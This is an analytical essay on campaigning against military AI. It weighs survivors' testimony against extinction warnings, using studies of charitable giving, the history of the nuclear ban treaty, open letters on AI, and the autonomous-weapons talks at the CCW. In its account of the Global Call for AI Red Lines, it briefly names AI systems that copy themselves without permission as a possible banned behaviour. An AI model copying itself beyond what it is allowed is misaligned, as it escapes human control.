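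The replication and the meta-analysis can be reconciled. A correlation of 0.05 means identifying a victim explains 0.25 per cent of the variation, which is just within the range that Maier and colleagues could not exclude. The effect may exist, but it is probably far smaller than the original experiments suggested.

Identifying a victim may also change what people feel without changing what they do. In several of the experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a picture or description of a child made people more emotional but no more willing to donate. In one experiment, a personal letter from the parents of a child with cancer made people more emotional but less willing to give than a description of the hospital's work did.

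Campaigners should therefore not assume that a photograph of one survivor will raise more support than a well-written account of many. Testimony can still be useful, because the experiments compare two ways of describing suffering, whereas landmine survivors also gave officials new information and helped write the rules on assistance. The weak results are mildly encouraging for opponents of autonomous weapons. Rosert and Sauer saw the lack of photographs of victims as a serious weakness of the campaign, but it may reduce public sympathy less than they feared.

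### How bad would extinction be?

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a thought experiment that separates two reasons for fearing extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted it and put it to members of the public. Participants compared three outcomes:

- A: there is no catastrophe.
- B: a catastrophe immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population.
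- C: a catastrophe immediately kills everyone.

Most people ranked A as the best and C as the worst. The researchers then asked them which was greater, the difference between A and B or the difference between B and C. Someone who mainly counts deaths should choose the first, because B kills 80 per cent of humanity and C only a further 20 per cent. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's future should choose the second, because people could recover from B but not from C. Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

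Only 23 per cent of the British participants and 19 per cent of the Americans did so. Other participants read altered versions of the question. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In another, it made people sterile without killing them. A third included a reminder that survivors could rebuild and have a long future. In the last, humanity would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness, unless everyone died. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

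| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23 | 19 | 37 |
| Zebras die | 44 | 35 | not asked |
| People become sterile | 47 | 29 | not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50 | 39 | not asked |
| Wonderful future if humanity survives | 77 | 67 | 77 |

All the increases are statistically significant except the one for sterility among Americans. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the victims' deaths and suffering and forget the future unless someone mentions it. On that reading, most of the public already thinks about extinction in a victim-centred way: they object to it because billions of people would die, and the loss of later generations adds relatively little to their objection.

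To persuade listeners that extinction is far worse than other disasters, a speaker would therefore have to talk about the future, preferably a wonderful one. This is awkward for someone warning about AI, who would have to describe technology as a mortal danger and also make a perfect future believable. The prompt is also extreme, since few people expect a world without any sadness. But people can want to prevent extinction without finding it uniquely bad. In a separate survey of 183 Americans by the same researchers, 78 per cent called extinction bad, and most felt strongly that someone should prevent it.

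That concern does not make preventing extinction a leading priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 251 Americans ranked eight goals for society. Reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind better healthcare, less poverty, better education, less homelessness, and law and order. It came ahead of only transport and car crashes. Yet when the researchers asked another 185 Americans about extinction alone, 63 per cent agreed that preventing it should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. The ranking is more informative because governments have to choose between goals.

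Despite the low ranking, participants seem to believe extinction is possible. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5 per cent, and the median participant in a smaller Chinese sample put it at 15 per cent. But the median American said the chance would have to be 30 per cent for extinction to deserve top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40 per cent.

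Coleman and colleagues tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In the first, half of 1,000 participants were asked to think about a risk to a city of one million people before considering a risk to everyone. This lowered the median probability at which they said preventing extinction should come first from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent, but it did not change how they would divide resources between extinction and everyday problems. In the second, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. This did not change their priorities, and it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 per cent to 5 per cent.

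These results suggest that arguments like Aguirre's about expected deaths will not persuade many members of the public. However, the researchers collected their data between July 2022 and March 2024, and AI has advanced a lot since then. They also asked about extinction from any cause, so the answers may not show how people would react to a warning about AI today.

### Testing messages about AI

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested warnings about AI directly in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and participants picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.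 Each person answered 15 questions and saw each message about three times.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came next, with modest scores, and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Messages about existential risk scored lowest on average. They ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

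The authors work in advocacy and communications. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI, one is at the communications agency Blue State, and one is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They recommend campaigns about everyday harms, the kind of work such organisations do. But they also take the danger of extinction seriously, and hope that public anger about jobs and children will lead to rules, such as safety tests and independent audits, that also reduce catastrophic risks. So they would have had reason to welcome a better result for the extinction messages.

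The method has more important limits. People had to choose a best and a worst message each time, so the scores show how the messages compare, not how many people each one would persuade. The study also tested only three messages about extinction. A single unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for the mental health theme, and the extinction messages might likewise have done better with different wording.

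Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the poor result. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast something can grow when it keeps doubling, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect reactions to AI. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines made participants more concerned about extinction, which also counts against the idea that people simply shut out such warnings.

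The test does not show that named victims are persuasive, either. Its most successful messages described threats to people's own work and families, and these worked better than vivid stories that felt remote from the audience. Outside the test, the authors note that Google searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" rose together in August 2025, when the press reported the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. This suggests that a named victim drew attention to regulation, but the authors warn that search data are volatile and do not predict lasting political action.

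Raine's story could frighten any American parent. Stories from Minab or Gaza are less likely to, because most Americans do not expect a missile to hit their child's school. In Hart and colleagues' first experiment, participants supported government aid much more strongly when the poor mothers lived in the United States than when they lived in Kenya, whether they read about one mother or millions. The distance between victim and audience may matter more than whether the victim has a name. People may think that a government should help its own citizens first, but the result is still discouraging for campaigners who ask powerful states to protect foreigners from their own weapons.

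### From a donation to a treaty

None of these experiments compares a survivor of an AI-assisted strike with a warning that AI could kill everyone. The Rokia experiments compare one hungry child with millions, Parfit's question compares two enormous catastrophes, and the message test compares extinction with unemployment and other threats. Even together, they don't show whether survivors' stories or extinction warnings move people more.

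Even a direct comparison might give different answers for donations and for policy. According to Hart and colleagues, earlier research on poverty in the United States found that people supported welfare programmes more after reading statistics than after reading about one poor person. Similarly, research on climate policy found more support after people read about many polar bears than about one. Readers may hold an individual responsible for his own troubles but see statistics as evidence of a problem that society must solve. Hart and colleagues did not reproduce this pattern in their own experiments, so it may be as fragile as the identifiable-victim effect. Weapons campaigns still face a similar difficulty, because a government can respond to the story of one wrongful strike with an apology or an inquiry, without accepting the general rule that a treaty requires.

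A donor can decide alone, in a minute, to give two dollars, but a government voting on a treaty has to consider its army, its allies and its rivals, and may be giving up a weapon for decades. Public opinion is often a weak influence on that decision. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that officials and institutions largely determine policy on subjects that voters do not consider pressing, and their own surveys in five countries found that AI ranked low among public concerns. In the survey that Rosert and Sauer cited, most Americans already opposed autonomous weapons, yet the US government resists binding limits. A better message might win over another tenth of the public without changing the outcome of treaty talks in Geneva.

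Average effects can also hide the reactions that matter most in diplomacy. If a photograph raises the average gift by 20 cents, everyone might have given slightly more, or 4 per cent of people might have given an extra five dollars while the rest ignored it. A charity raises the same amount either way, but a treaty campaign would gain much more from the second case if the 4 per cent included a foreign minister who was free to act.

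Researchers could get closer to an answer by sending legislators' offices the same treaty proposal with one of three opening pages, about a survivor, extinction or neither, and recording who agreed to a meeting or supported a motion. They could not repeat the experiment at a diplomatic conference, because delegates there hear every appeal and talk to one another. No one can find out what President Karzai would have decided in December 2008 if his ambassador had spent the evening with a researcher worried about human extinction instead of with Soraj Ghulam Habib.

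## How did the nuclear ban join survivors' testimony to a threat to everyone?

Nuclear weapons offer a better test than a survey does of whether the two appeals can work together. Survivors can describe what the weapons did to them, and a large nuclear war could threaten everyone else. Campaigners have used both arguments against the weapons since the 1950s.

### Two responses to the Bikini test

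On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Radioactive ash fell on Japanese fishing boats, and all 23 crew members of one, the *Daigo Fukuryu Maru*, developed acute radiation sickness. The test alarmed scientists in Europe and America and led the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, known in Japanese as hibakusha, to organise.

That December the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC radio talk called "Man's Peril". According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, he drew on the expert testimony of scientists and military strategists. The following July, Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists issued *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955). They asked readers to set aside the conflict between communists and anti-communists and think of themselves "only as members of a biological species".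 They promised to try to avoid words that would appeal to one group more than another. This probably made the manifesto easier to accept on both sides of the Cold War, because an appeal based on the victims of American bombs could have looked partisan.

The signatories argued that the public still thought of nuclear war as the loss of cities. They wrote that the world might recover within a few centuries even if everyone in London, New York and Moscow died. But a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb could spread radioactive dust over a much wider area, and a war with many such bombs might kill everyone. Parfit later made much the same comparison in his thought experiment.

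The Russell-Einstein Manifesto called for the abolition of war. Its signatories expected any ban on hydrogen bombs to collapse once fighting began, because each side would fear losing to an enemy that built them first, so they welcomed a ban "only as a first step". Their fear for the species led them to ask for much more than a weapons treaty, and they admitted that abolishing war would require "distasteful" limits on national sovereignty.

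The Manifesto mentions the Japanese fishermen and their contaminated catch, and uses Hiroshima to measure the power of newer bombs, but it doesn't mention the hibakusha or the people of the Marshall Islands. It does acknowledge that the word "mankind" feels "vague and abstract", and that people hardly grasp that they, their children and their grandchildren are in danger. To overcome this, it asks readers to imagine losing their own families, though it could have quoted someone who had lost theirs.

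Terumi Tanaka, one such survivor, was 13 and at home, about three kilometres from the centre of the explosion, when the bomb hit Nagasaki. In his *Nobel Prize lecture*, Tanaka (2024) described walking into the ruins with his mother three days later. He said that what he saw "could hardly be described as human deaths". The bomb killed five of his relatives. He found one aunt's charred body 400 metres from the centre, along with her grandson's. Another aunt had just died of her burns, and the family cremated her themselves.

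For years few people outside Japan heard such accounts. Tanaka said that the occupying forces kept survivors silent for seven years and that the Japanese government then abandoned them. Nihon Hidankyo's *No More Hibakusha*, a guide to survivors' writings, gives the example of Nobuko Yamamoto, who lost her husband and elder daughter at Hiroshima. She wrote a memoir in English two years later and sent it to *Time* magazine, but the occupation's censors confiscated it. Her case shows that survivors' accounts could be erased without any talk of human extinction.

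After the Bikini test, more than 30 million people signed a Japanese petition against nuclear weapons. In August 1956 survivors founded Nihon Hidankyo, a national confederation. They declared that they would "save humanity from its crisis through the lessons learned from our experiences", and save themselves as well. They demanded the abolition of nuclear weapons and compensation from the state that had waged the war. Like the scientists a year earlier, the survivors appealed on behalf of all humanity, but they also sought compensation for people already injured.

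Survivors got part of what they asked for. A Japanese law of 1957 gave them free medical examinations, and later laws added benefits, but Tanaka said the government still refused to compensate the families of the dead. For many years the laws also excluded survivors living abroad, including Koreans who had returned home after the war. Nihon Hidankyo worked with their associations, in and out of court, until survivors abroad received nearly the same support as those in Japan.

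### From deterrence to the effects of a bomb

Governments have mainly discussed nuclear weapons in terms of deterrence, the idea that a state will not attack if it expects a devastating counterattack. Between March 2013 and December 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences that focused instead on what a nuclear explosion does to people and whether anyone could help them afterwards. Doctors, aid workers and survivors know more about this than the strategists who are the natural experts on deterrence.

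Norway hosted the first conference, in Oslo, and 127 governments took part. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents and statements from the conference on the Humanitarian Impact* lists speakers from the Red Cross, the World Food Programme and Norway's radiation protection authority, as well as Karipbek Kuyukov of the ATOM Project, a campaign begun in Kazakhstan against nuclear testing. In the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chair's summary Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2013), the foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, concluded that probably no state or international body could deal adequately with the immediate emergency after a nuclear detonation or give victims enough help. In *Paving the way for an international ban on nuclear weapons*, the campaign group Article 36 credited the conference with helping to recast nuclear weapons as an "unacceptable humanitarian threat" rather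 than a question of security and deterrence.

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, boycotted the Oslo meeting. They said it would "divert discussion and focus" from existing forums such as the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, replied that the Conference had failed for more than 15 years even to agree on a programme of work. The reply is convincing because the Conference was holding no negotiations that the meeting could disrupt. Governments were accusing victims' advocates of distraction, the same charge such advocates make against people who warn of extinction.

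Attendance rose to 146 states in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), and to 158 in Vienna that December. Reif (2015), in *Nuclear Impact Meeting Is Largest Yet*, notes that the Vienna meeting also had a broader focus. The United States and Britain attended for the first time. Inter Press Service reported testimony from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and of nuclear tests in Australia, Kazakhstan and the Marshall Islands.

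The organisers in Vienna alternated scientific talks with testimony. Michelle Thomas, who grew up in Utah during more than 100 above-ground nuclear tests, described cancer and other illnesses in her community. InDepthNews quotes her as saying, "Our own country was bombing the hell out of us".

Testimony from the test sites challenged deterrence in a way that testimony from Hiroshima could not. Thomas described harm that her own government caused in peacetime while developing its deterrent. That government therefore couldn't answer her as a government can answer a hibakusha, by saying that it keeps nuclear weapons so that nobody will ever use them again.

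The scientists connected these local injuries to a danger for everyone. The ICRC noted new evidence that even a limited use of nuclear weapons would affect global temperatures, food production and the world economy. Soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere and block sunlight, so harvests could fail in countries outside the war. The same explosions would harm a child under the bomb and a farmer in one of those countries. Campaigners could appeal to both survivors' testimony and the threat to everyone, because the evidence for one led to the other.

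### Why the nuclear powers were not persuaded

The campaigner Akira Kawasaki told Inter Press Service in Vienna that governments "simply cannot" hear this evidence and these stories without acting, but some could. In *UK intervention at the Vienna Conference on the Humanitarian Impact*, Susan le Jeune d'Allegeershecque (2014) said Britain agreed that using nuclear weapons could have devastating humanitarian consequences, but Britain kept its weapons. The American representative, Adam Scheinman, said a "clear understanding" of those consequences had guided his country's efforts for decades, according to Inter Press Service.

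Defence ministries had struggled to show that landmines were useful enough to justify the injuries. But nuclear deterrence is supposed to work because the weapons' effects are so terrible, so the nuclear powers could accept everything the witnesses said and still conclude that they should keep them. Tanaka's account of Nagasaki and warnings about human survival both give states a reason never to fight a nuclear war, but supporters of deterrence believe that keeping the weapons is how to avoid one.

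Opponents therefore have to show that deterrence will eventually fail. Xolisa Mabhongo, the South African diplomat who presided over the ban treaty's first review conference, argued that the idea of keeping the weapons forever and never using them, even by accident, "defies credibility", as allAfrica (2026) reported. Arithmetic supports him. If the chance of nuclear use were 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding it for a century would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would be about 90 per cent. Nobody knows the true figure, and a defender of deterrence can answer that a century without nuclear weapons might bring more large conventional wars. But the argument over deterrence is the one that matters, and neither survivors' testimony nor warnings of extinction can settle it.

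Beatrice Fihn, who then led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), made another argument against deterrence in the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *The Key to a World without Nuclear Weapons*. She argued that when some states rely on nuclear weapons, others, such as North Korea, want them too, which makes a nuclear attack more likely.

### Both appeals in one treaty

Governments that wanted a ban negotiated one in New York in 2017 without the nuclear powers. Setsuko Thurlow, who survived the bombing of Hiroshima at 13, addressed them during the talks. On 7 July, 122 states voted to adopt the *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017).

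The treaty's preamble states that the risks of nuclear weapons "concern the security of all humanity". The next paragraph refers to "grave implications for human survival" and for the environment, the economy, food security and the health of current and future generations, but does not predict extinction. It also says the weapons disproportionately affect women and girls, partly because of radiation. Two paragraphs later, the treaty recognises the "unacceptable suffering" of the hibakusha and of people affected by testing, and then the disproportionate impact on indigenous peoples.

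The preamble also uses "humanity" to mean humane treatment. It borrows the language of the Martens Clause to call any use of nuclear weapons "abhorrent to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". It also describes a world without nuclear weapons as serving "both national and collective security interests", an argument closer to Cold War arms control than to the landmine campaign.

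The Japan Times (2017) reported that the original draft mentioned hibakusha and victims of testing, and that negotiators added a passage on indigenous people, including Aboriginal Australians and Marshall Islanders, during the talks. Indigenous-led organisations had sent the drafters a statement about the more than 2,000 nuclear tests worldwide, writing that their communities had "borne the brunt of these deadly experiments". Chatham House's *Nuclear agreement breaks new ground on inclusion* (2024) credits the range of people involved for the progressive text. The timing fits that explanation but does not prove that the statement caused the change. Indigenous people were missing at first because the drafters had left them out of the passage on victims, not because the universal language had pushed them out.

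Articles 6 and 7 of the treaty turn concern for victims into duties. Article 6 requires each member state to provide medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to people under its jurisdiction affected by the use or testing of nuclear weapons, and to help them take part in social and economic life. The state must also take "necessary and appropriate measures" to clean up contaminated land. These duties are less detailed than those owed to cluster munition victims, and do not require a national plan or budget. Article 7 requires other members to help affected member states if they are able to. It also makes any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for assisting those states.

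The last of these duties has little practical effect, because the states that carried out the large test programmes have not joined the treaty. If a family in Kazakhstan, which has joined, becomes ill from Soviet tests, Kazakhstan must provide care and may ask other members for help, but Russia owes the family nothing under the treaty. Kawasaki (2026), in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*, a newsletter on the review conference, notes that Japan has not joined. Its government therefore does not have even the duty to provide care under Article 6 to the hibakusha, the first victims that the treaty names.

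Nine years after the vote, the treaty also lacks a reliable source of money for victims, though it gives them a legal claim on the states that joined. At the review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026, member states agreed on an international mechanism to help victims but put off creating a trust fund, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Melissa Parke (2026), in *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review*, describes the mechanism as voluntary.

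### Norms without disarmament

The treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021. By late November 2026 it had 75 member states, and another 26 had signed without ratifying, so slightly more than half of the world's countries had made some commitment to it. But growth has slowed, as the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* had already counted 74 ratifications in September 2025. At least 21 of the 122 states that voted for the text have not signed it.

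The campaign has won two Nobel Peace Prizes, one awarded to ICAN in 2017 for helping to bring about the treaty and one to Nihon Hidankyo in 2024. Kuramitsu (2024) reports in *Japanese A-Bomb Survivors Group Wins Nobel Peace Prize* that the second prize recognised the survivors' work to remind people of the horror of nuclear weapons and strengthen the taboo against using them. In the Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Presentation Speech 2024* (2024), the speaker called the survivors' role in establishing that taboo "unique" and said that their stories "humanise history". The prizes show that the campaign is respected, but they are weaker evidence that survivors' stories have prevented nuclear war, since deterrence and luck could also explain why no state has used the weapons in war since 1945.

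No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban treaty. allAfrica reported at the opening of the review conference that more than 12,000 warheads remained and that the total was likely to grow. Critics can fairly object that the treaty's members have banned weapons they did not have. By contrast, some signatories of the cluster munition treaty, such as Britain, had stockpiles to destroy.

Campaigners reply that this is the wrong measure for now. ICAN points out in *A ban on nuclear weapons* that nuclear weapons had been the only weapons of mass destruction without a comprehensive global ban, so the treaty closed a gap in the law. The Arms Control Association accepts that the treaty will not eliminate any weapons by itself, but argues that it can help make them illegitimate and strengthen the norm against using them. The treaty also bars members from hosting another country's nuclear weapons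 or helping anyone acquire them, so an American ally with US bombs on its territory would have to have them removed if it joined.

This reply is reasonable, but it describes what a norm might do, and the evidence so far is discouraging. The governments that own nuclear weapons don't yet behave as if the treaty has made the weapons less respectable. In his Nobel lecture, Tanaka said that Russia was threatening to use nuclear weapons in its war against Ukraine, and that an Israeli minister had spoken of possibly using them in Gaza. The review conference expressed alarm in its declaration at growing reliance on deterrence and at the modernisation of arsenals, according to Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

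Older approaches have not done better lately. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 and was not replaced, leaving the two countries with no binding limits for the first time since 1972. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, have failed to agree on an outcome at three review conferences in a row. So the ban's failure to reduce arsenals does not show that governments would have disarmed if campaigners had talked about security instead.

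It is also hard to say which appeal produced the treaty. Tanaka believes that survivors' testimony at the three conferences led to the negotiations. But both appeals had been familiar for decades. The Manifesto warned of universal death in 1955, and hibakusha had testified at the UN since 1978. In 2017 supporters of a ban also had a forum where the nuclear powers could not veto the result, similar to the one campaigners against landmines had in 1997. The combined appeal was enough to persuade many states without nuclear weapons, once they could proceed without the nuclear powers.

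### What carries over to AI

Nuclear survivors have experienced a small version of the catastrophe they warn about. Tanaka explained that half of the Nagasaki bomb's energy became a shock wave, 35 per cent heat, and 15 per cent radiation. A modern warhead injures people in the same ways, and scientists can estimate the combined effects of many warheads. An AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction would leave no survivors, and its physical effects are unknown. An AI-assisted strike injured Barakat in Syria, but it was not a small AI takeover, because people gave the software its task and ordered the attack.

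The contrast is less sharp for compensation. Nuclear weapons have known effects, but no one can tell from a cancer what caused it. Under Japan's 1957 law, the government paid medical expenses only for illnesses that the health minister accepted as related to the bomb. Victims of AI-assisted strikes have similar difficulty finding out whether software chose the target. Article 6 of the nuclear ban is a partial model because it covers testing as well as use. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise promise care to people injured by the weapons in trials or in war.

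Drafters could more easily copy the preamble to the nuclear ban treaty, which mentions human survival without claiming that everyone will die and names the people already harmed a few lines later. The *Statement on AI Risk* is only one sentence long, too short to do all of that. It is closer to the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, since eminent people signed both and neither includes testimony from victims. But the Manifesto also explains how the danger would arise, says that the worst outcome is uncertain and proposes a remedy.

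Many of the people who would draft such a text already work on both subjects. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) reports that people in the field had spent the previous two months working on autonomous weapons in Geneva, cluster munitions in Laos and various other arms in New York.

The nuclear example applies most directly where AI might help to start a nuclear war. Hibakusha and people from the test sites could describe the injuries, even though the cause of the war would be new. According to Parke, some of the more than 80 side events at the review conference in New York dealt with AI and nuclear weapons. At the same conference, Thurlow told delegates about her sister Ayako and Ayako's four-year-old child, who begged for water until they died. She then asked every nation to join the treaty. Fewer and fewer people can give such testimony. Tanaka said in 2024 that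 the survivors' average age was 85, and that in ten years only a handful might still be able to speak.

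## Have appeals to all humanity widened the coalition?

Many voters and officials feel little connection to the people their armed forces kill abroad. Defenders of the extinction framing argue that a danger to everyone gives these voters and officials a personal reason to want limits on AI. A voter in Ohio may regard a civilian's death in Iraq as a sad but normal part of war. If she comes to believe that military AI could endanger her own family, she may support limits that would also protect Iraqis, even if her feelings about them haven't changed.

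The warning may fail to persuade her, or it may persuade her to support limits that do nothing for a family in Iraq, such as a ban on AI far more capable than any weapon now in use.

A coalition can also widen by gaining more signatories, more political variety among them, more governments, or the particular governments that would have to give something up, such as those that build autonomous weapons. One kind of growth doesn't guarantee another, since a letter can attract a hundred thousand names without any government's support, and a treaty adopted by a hundred governments may not affect the largest arsenals.

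### The researchers' letter of 2015

The Future of Life Institute released its open letter on autonomous weapons at an AI conference in Buenos Aires in July 2015. It was signed by 4,667 AI and robotics researchers and more than 20,000 other people. The signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the linguist Noam Chomsky, a lifelong critic of American wars.

The signatories wanted to prevent an arms race, so they called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists, dictators and warlords, who could use them to kill members of a chosen ethnic group. They also did not want weapons makers to "tarnish their field" and turn the public against AI.

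The letter is weak evidence for the extinction framing because it does not mention extinction and its argument is close to Stuart Russell's appeal to self-interest. Leaving extinction out may have helped it attract signatures. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun both signed, although LeCun has since dismissed fears that AI will wipe out humanity. He probably would not have signed a letter that required him to share those fears.

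The researchers brought technical authority, which helped when diplomats dismissed the weapons as science fiction. But signing required little of them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the letter. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the blog post on the change, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help them support national security. The letter opposed only weapons beyond meaningful human control, so it left signatories' companies much room to work with armies, and Google's change does not strictly contradict it.

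### From Prince Harry to Steve Bannon

The same institute published a much shorter text in October 2025, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The signatories include Prince Harry; Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; the former Irish president Mary Robinson; and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. More than 100,000 people have signed.

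The 2025 call's signatories are much more politically varied than those of the one-sentence warning of May 2023, who were mostly scientists and company heads. If the reply is only that a threat to everyone can unite people who agree on little else, the 2025 call supports it.

But neither the call nor its preamble mentions autonomous weapons, targeting software or anyone whom AI has already harmed. The preamble lists "national security risks" alongside economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and dignity, and possible extinction as concerns about superintelligence. The prohibition would not cover the Kargu-2, Lavender or Maven, because none is anywhere near superintelligent.

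That silence probably made the coalition easier to assemble. Another signatory, Admiral Mike Mullen, was the most senior American military officer from 2007 to 2011. He and Rice held office while the United States was killing people, including civilians, with remotely piloted drones, and they could sign without reconsidering any of those strikes. Some signatories from the security world, and perhaps some on the nationalist right, might not have signed if the call had included a paragraph about the victims.

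A campaign can also find unlikely allies without warning of a threat to everyone. In April 1996 fifteen retired American generals and admirals, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, published an open letter asking President Clinton to support a ban on landmines. They called a ban humane and "militarily responsible". They had direct experience of the weapon, and they supported the same treaty that survivors wanted. Their support was not enough to bring the United States into the treaty.

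### Does the Red Lines call join the two agendas?

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* comes closer to combining the movements. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, with support from more than 200 prominent people and more than 70 organisations. Its supporters asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear limits that AI must never cross, and on ways to enforce them.

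The call itself warns of engineered pandemics, mass unemployment, "systematic human rights violations" and a loss of meaningful human control over AI. It does not mention weapons that choose their own targets, but the accompanying explanation does, in its examples of possible red lines. Governments might forbid AI from launching nuclear weapons, and might also ban weapons that kill people without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and AI systems that copy themselves without permission.

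People who fear an AI takeover and people who fear drones could therefore both find their concern in the same document, which covers a wider range of concerns than the superintelligence call. However, the organisers presented these limits as examples for governments to consider, so a government could adopt the one on self-copying AI, ignore the one on weapons and still claim to have answered the call. The call also includes no testimony from victims and no promise to help them.

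### The coalition of states

Governments have mostly joined through a different route, in which humanitarian organisations and the Red Cross have been prominent. Three regional meetings called for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons: Latin American and Caribbean states in Costa Rica in February 2023, Caribbean leaders that September, and West African states in Freetown in April 2024.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to adopt Resolution 80/57, which encouraged the CCW talks. The United States and Russia voted against it. A year earlier, only three states had opposed a similar resolution, and the United States was not one of them. Its opposing vote followed a change of administration, so it is weak evidence about the effect of either appeal, but it came after two and a half years of prominent extinction warnings.

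The group of states prepared to start negotiating has also grown. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes a joint statement in September 2025 by 42 states that were ready to negotiate within the CCW, based on a draft its expert group had been revising. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the number had risen to over 70 by August 2026, including 66 members of the CCW. These governments were endorsing a legal draft with disputed terms such as "context-appropriate human judgment and control", so it is hard to say which argument for limits, if any single one, persuaded them.

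Campaigners and journalists give very different totals for the coalition, depending on what a state must support to be counted. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports the October 2026 vote in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, gives Stop Killer Robots' worldwide estimate from just before the Review Conference. Jurist gives the coalition's count during the conference.

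| Position | Date | States |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to negotiate on the basis of the CCW draft | September 2025 | 42 |
| In favour of Resolution 80/57 | December 2025 | 164 |
| Ready to negotiate on the basis of the CCW draft | August 2026 | over 70 |
| In favour of a resolution asking the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | October 2026 | 163 |
| Support a legally binding instrument | November 2026, before the conference | 130 |
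| Support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one | November 2026, during the conference | 98 |

The 163 votes are the easiest to misread, because an "instrument" may be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, and a government could vote yes without wanting binding law. The 130 must include some states outside the CCW, which has only 128 members, several of them opposed. The campaign headlined the last count *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist described some of the 98 as only open to negotiating one. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) also put the number of states behind binding rules at around 100.

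Even the lower figures are a large majority, and no appeal about superintelligence has won comparable government support for a ban. The comparison is not quite fair, because diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and the proposal to ban superintelligence is much newer. But defenders of the coalition reply cannot yet point to a group of states that the extinction framing brought in.

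### What the Review Conference decided

Supporters of a treaty went to Geneva in November 2026 with several versions of a timetable. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. The CCW adopts binding rules on a particular weapon in the form of a protocol. The timetable from Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, allowed an extra year, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028.

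The need for consensus weakened the proposal during the last night of bargaining. Løvold (2026) traces the changes in wording hour by hour in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. On Friday afternoon, the text on the screen included a promise of negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone understood. Supporters of a treaty then gave up the word "protocol" to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning, they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both were gone.

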